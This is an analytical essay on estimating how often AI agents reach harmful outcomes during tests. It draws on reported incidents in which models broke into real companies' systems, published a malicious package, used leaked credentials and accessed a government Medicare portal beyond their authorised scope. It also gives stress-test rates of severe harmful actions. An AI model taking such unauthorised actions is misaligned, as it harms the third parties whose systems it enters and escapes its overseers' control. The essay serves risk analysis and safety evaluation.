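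Each run took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. Neither account gives a cost.

The models could reach the public internet, but the testers believed they could reach only a small made-up network. On the testers' map, the reach probability F for "the agent has copied a real company's user records" is zero at every budget and time limit, and the outcome's expected cost is infinite. Multiplying F by harm or discounting it by distance still gives zero, and applying a threshold leaves the outcome off the list. The plain reachable set would also have left it out, because even a valid proof that the outcome was impossible would have been about the wrong network.

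An analyst can allow for this by assigning some probability to the map being wrong. The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments also works for flawed maps. If an outcome is impossible on the map, its probability is the chance that the map is wrong times the chance of the outcome if the map is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has misconfigured a test, and a one in a thousand chance per run that a misconfigured test leads to a break-in. The risk is one in 100,000 per run, which is easily enough to justify checking the connection first. Anthropic says that careful validation of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

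If the map had included the connection, the probability of reaching these outcomes would have been high enough to flag them. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models used only basic techniques. The runs also stayed within the time and tokens allowed for an ordinary test, so a budget set at that level would not have ruled these outcomes out.

Weightings based on steps depend on which route the analyst counts. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found a real company with nearly the same name, and then at most 45 more to download every user's email address. With a discount of γ = 0.99, an outcome 1,800 steps away keeps about one 70-millionth of its weight, while one 45 steps away keeps 64%. Discounted reachability uses the best route, so an analyst who took the distance from the logs of past runs would have dismissed an outcome that was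 close.

The testers had also put their wrong map into the prompt, which may have made the break-ins more likely as well as harder to foresee. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the prompt, but by September it had partly withdrawn this explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. So a correct prompt might have prevented some of the harm, but probably not all of it.

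### One in 69 million, or four in five

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have got online, and found that six had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A tester who picked a thousand of those runs at random would have had a 96% chance of finding no break-in. But by the many-runs formula, 141,006 runs with that level of risk are almost certain to include at least one break-in.

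The count soon rose because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which, from January, contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But the 481 million transcripts include training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of sub-agents, and most of those probably gave the model no chance to break into anything.

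A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model could not solve its task legitimately. Neither account includes that number. Anthropic simulated such conditions with tasks that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

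These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded their surroundings were fake. Even if the true rate for Mythos 5 were a tenth as high, ten such runs would have a more than 50% chance of producing at least one severely harmful action.

Describing break-ins as "rare per run but likely across all runs" therefore fits the totals but hides how unevenly the risk was spread. A break-in was probably close to impossible in most runs and likely in a few. The four Opus 4.7 runs all hit the same company because its name resembled that of the fictional target, so they are closer to one event than to four. All seven runs used tests from the same supplier.

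This clustering matters because the many-runs formula assumes that runs fail independently. In the invented example, with a one in 100,000 risk per run, 141,006 independent runs would have a 76% chance of at least one break-in. If all the runs share one environment, and therefore the same possible mistake, the chance of any break-in is only about 1%. But if the mistake is present, about 141 runs end in a break-in. The expected number of break-ins is 1.4 either way. A company that has seen no incidents in 100,000 runs of one environment has therefore learned a good deal about that environment but very little about the next one.

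A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic counted this as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays.

Whether 5.5% is low depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

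The frequency also depends on details that a coarse model of states would probably leave out. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident with the same tools, network and target defences, the model took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A more forceful note from the operator to the same effect reduced the rate to zero.

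### The Medicare statistics portal

In the second case, in June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test that gave an agent an ordinary research task, finding information online about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

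In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. The agent was supposed to look things up online, so nobody was mistaken about its internet connection. The map of reachable outcomes omitted a flaw in somebody else's server, which even a perfect list of the agent's own tools and permissions would not have shown. As in Karp's example of the company home page, the agent's authority depended on how the server behaved, and Services Australia confirmed the flaw only on 15 September.

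Checking the configuration can't correct this kind of error. An analyst could instead assume that some fraction of public websites have flaws the agent can find. If that fraction were one in a thousand and the agent visited 50 sites per run, it would reach at least one such site in about 5% of runs. Failing at the health institute did not end the run, so the agent could try the next site.

Weighting by reach probability would therefore probably have flagged "the agent gets into some government website", though not this particular portal. Weighting by expected harm might have ranked the outcome low. NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'* reports the deputy prime minister's view that the data was not especially sensitive, and that it has since become public. Yet the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for new AI legislation. An estimate of harm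 that covered only the stolen data would have missed most of these consequences.

The public figures allow only a very rough estimate of how often such a breach happens. OpenAI found this one while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One breach in two billion runs would be a rate of 0.00000005%, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those runs had internet access, or how many involved a website that refused a request. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the public details as limited, and the press accounts don't give the number of steps, the running time or the cost.

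A case from the UK's AI Security Institute also shows that knowing accurately what an agent is connected to is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, for which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Meta's case looks more like Anthropic's four. NDTV Profit reports that a setup error gave one of Meta's models internet access during a security test, and that the model got into another company's systems. The report gives no figures that would allow a comparison.

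### How late anyone noticed

When an agent is racing a defender, the relevant weight is the probability that the agent finishes first. In most of these cases, detection was too slow for there to be much of a contest. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach about 54 days after it happened and took another 30 days to notify Services Australia. It sent the notification to a public mailbox, where staff first saw it the next day. Anthropic found its January incident in August. It reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had noticed anything. Given these delays, the 14-day median detection time that Mandiant reports for intrusions in general seems too short for agents.

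The software repository removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked credentials that the model then used. The model had taken about 1,400 actions to publish the package, so there was far more time to stop it before publication than after, but nobody was monitoring the run live.

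### What the public record leaves out

All of these cases are public because a company looked for them and chose to disclose them, or because outsiders found traces. OpenAI cautioned that the cases it publishes do not reflect how often its models misbehave (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The next month, it disclosed two incidents that it classed as critical but had discovered only months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

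METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Counting incidents by company would make Anthropic's models look seven times as troublesome as OpenAI's, and other developers' models look faultless, but the difference may be mainly in how much each company publishes.

Failed attempts are even harder to find. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes one. The evaluation lab Transluce came across data about agents' activities on the open web and found that agents which seemed to come from OpenAI had unsuccessfully tried a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education website. Without a count of such failures, nobody can estimate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which the retry formulas require.

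The settings were also unusual. The Anthropic incidents happened in tests where a model had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The Medicare agent had a harmless task but also lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. If so, the frequencies for a deployed agent like the accounts agent could be far lower. But the outcomes the models could reach would matter just as much to anyone who could remove or evade the safeguards.

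The largest gap is the lack of a record of reachable outcomes that did not happen. For software flaws, Jacobs and colleagues had a full catalogue to compare with the recorded attacks, so they could measure both coverage and efficiency. With a few incidents and no catalogue, an analyst can judge only coverage, and the plain reachable set would score 100% on every case where the map was right because it flags everything. To measure efficiency for agents, a developer would have to list the reachable outcomes before the runs and then record which ones the agents attempted, which they achieved and which never came up.
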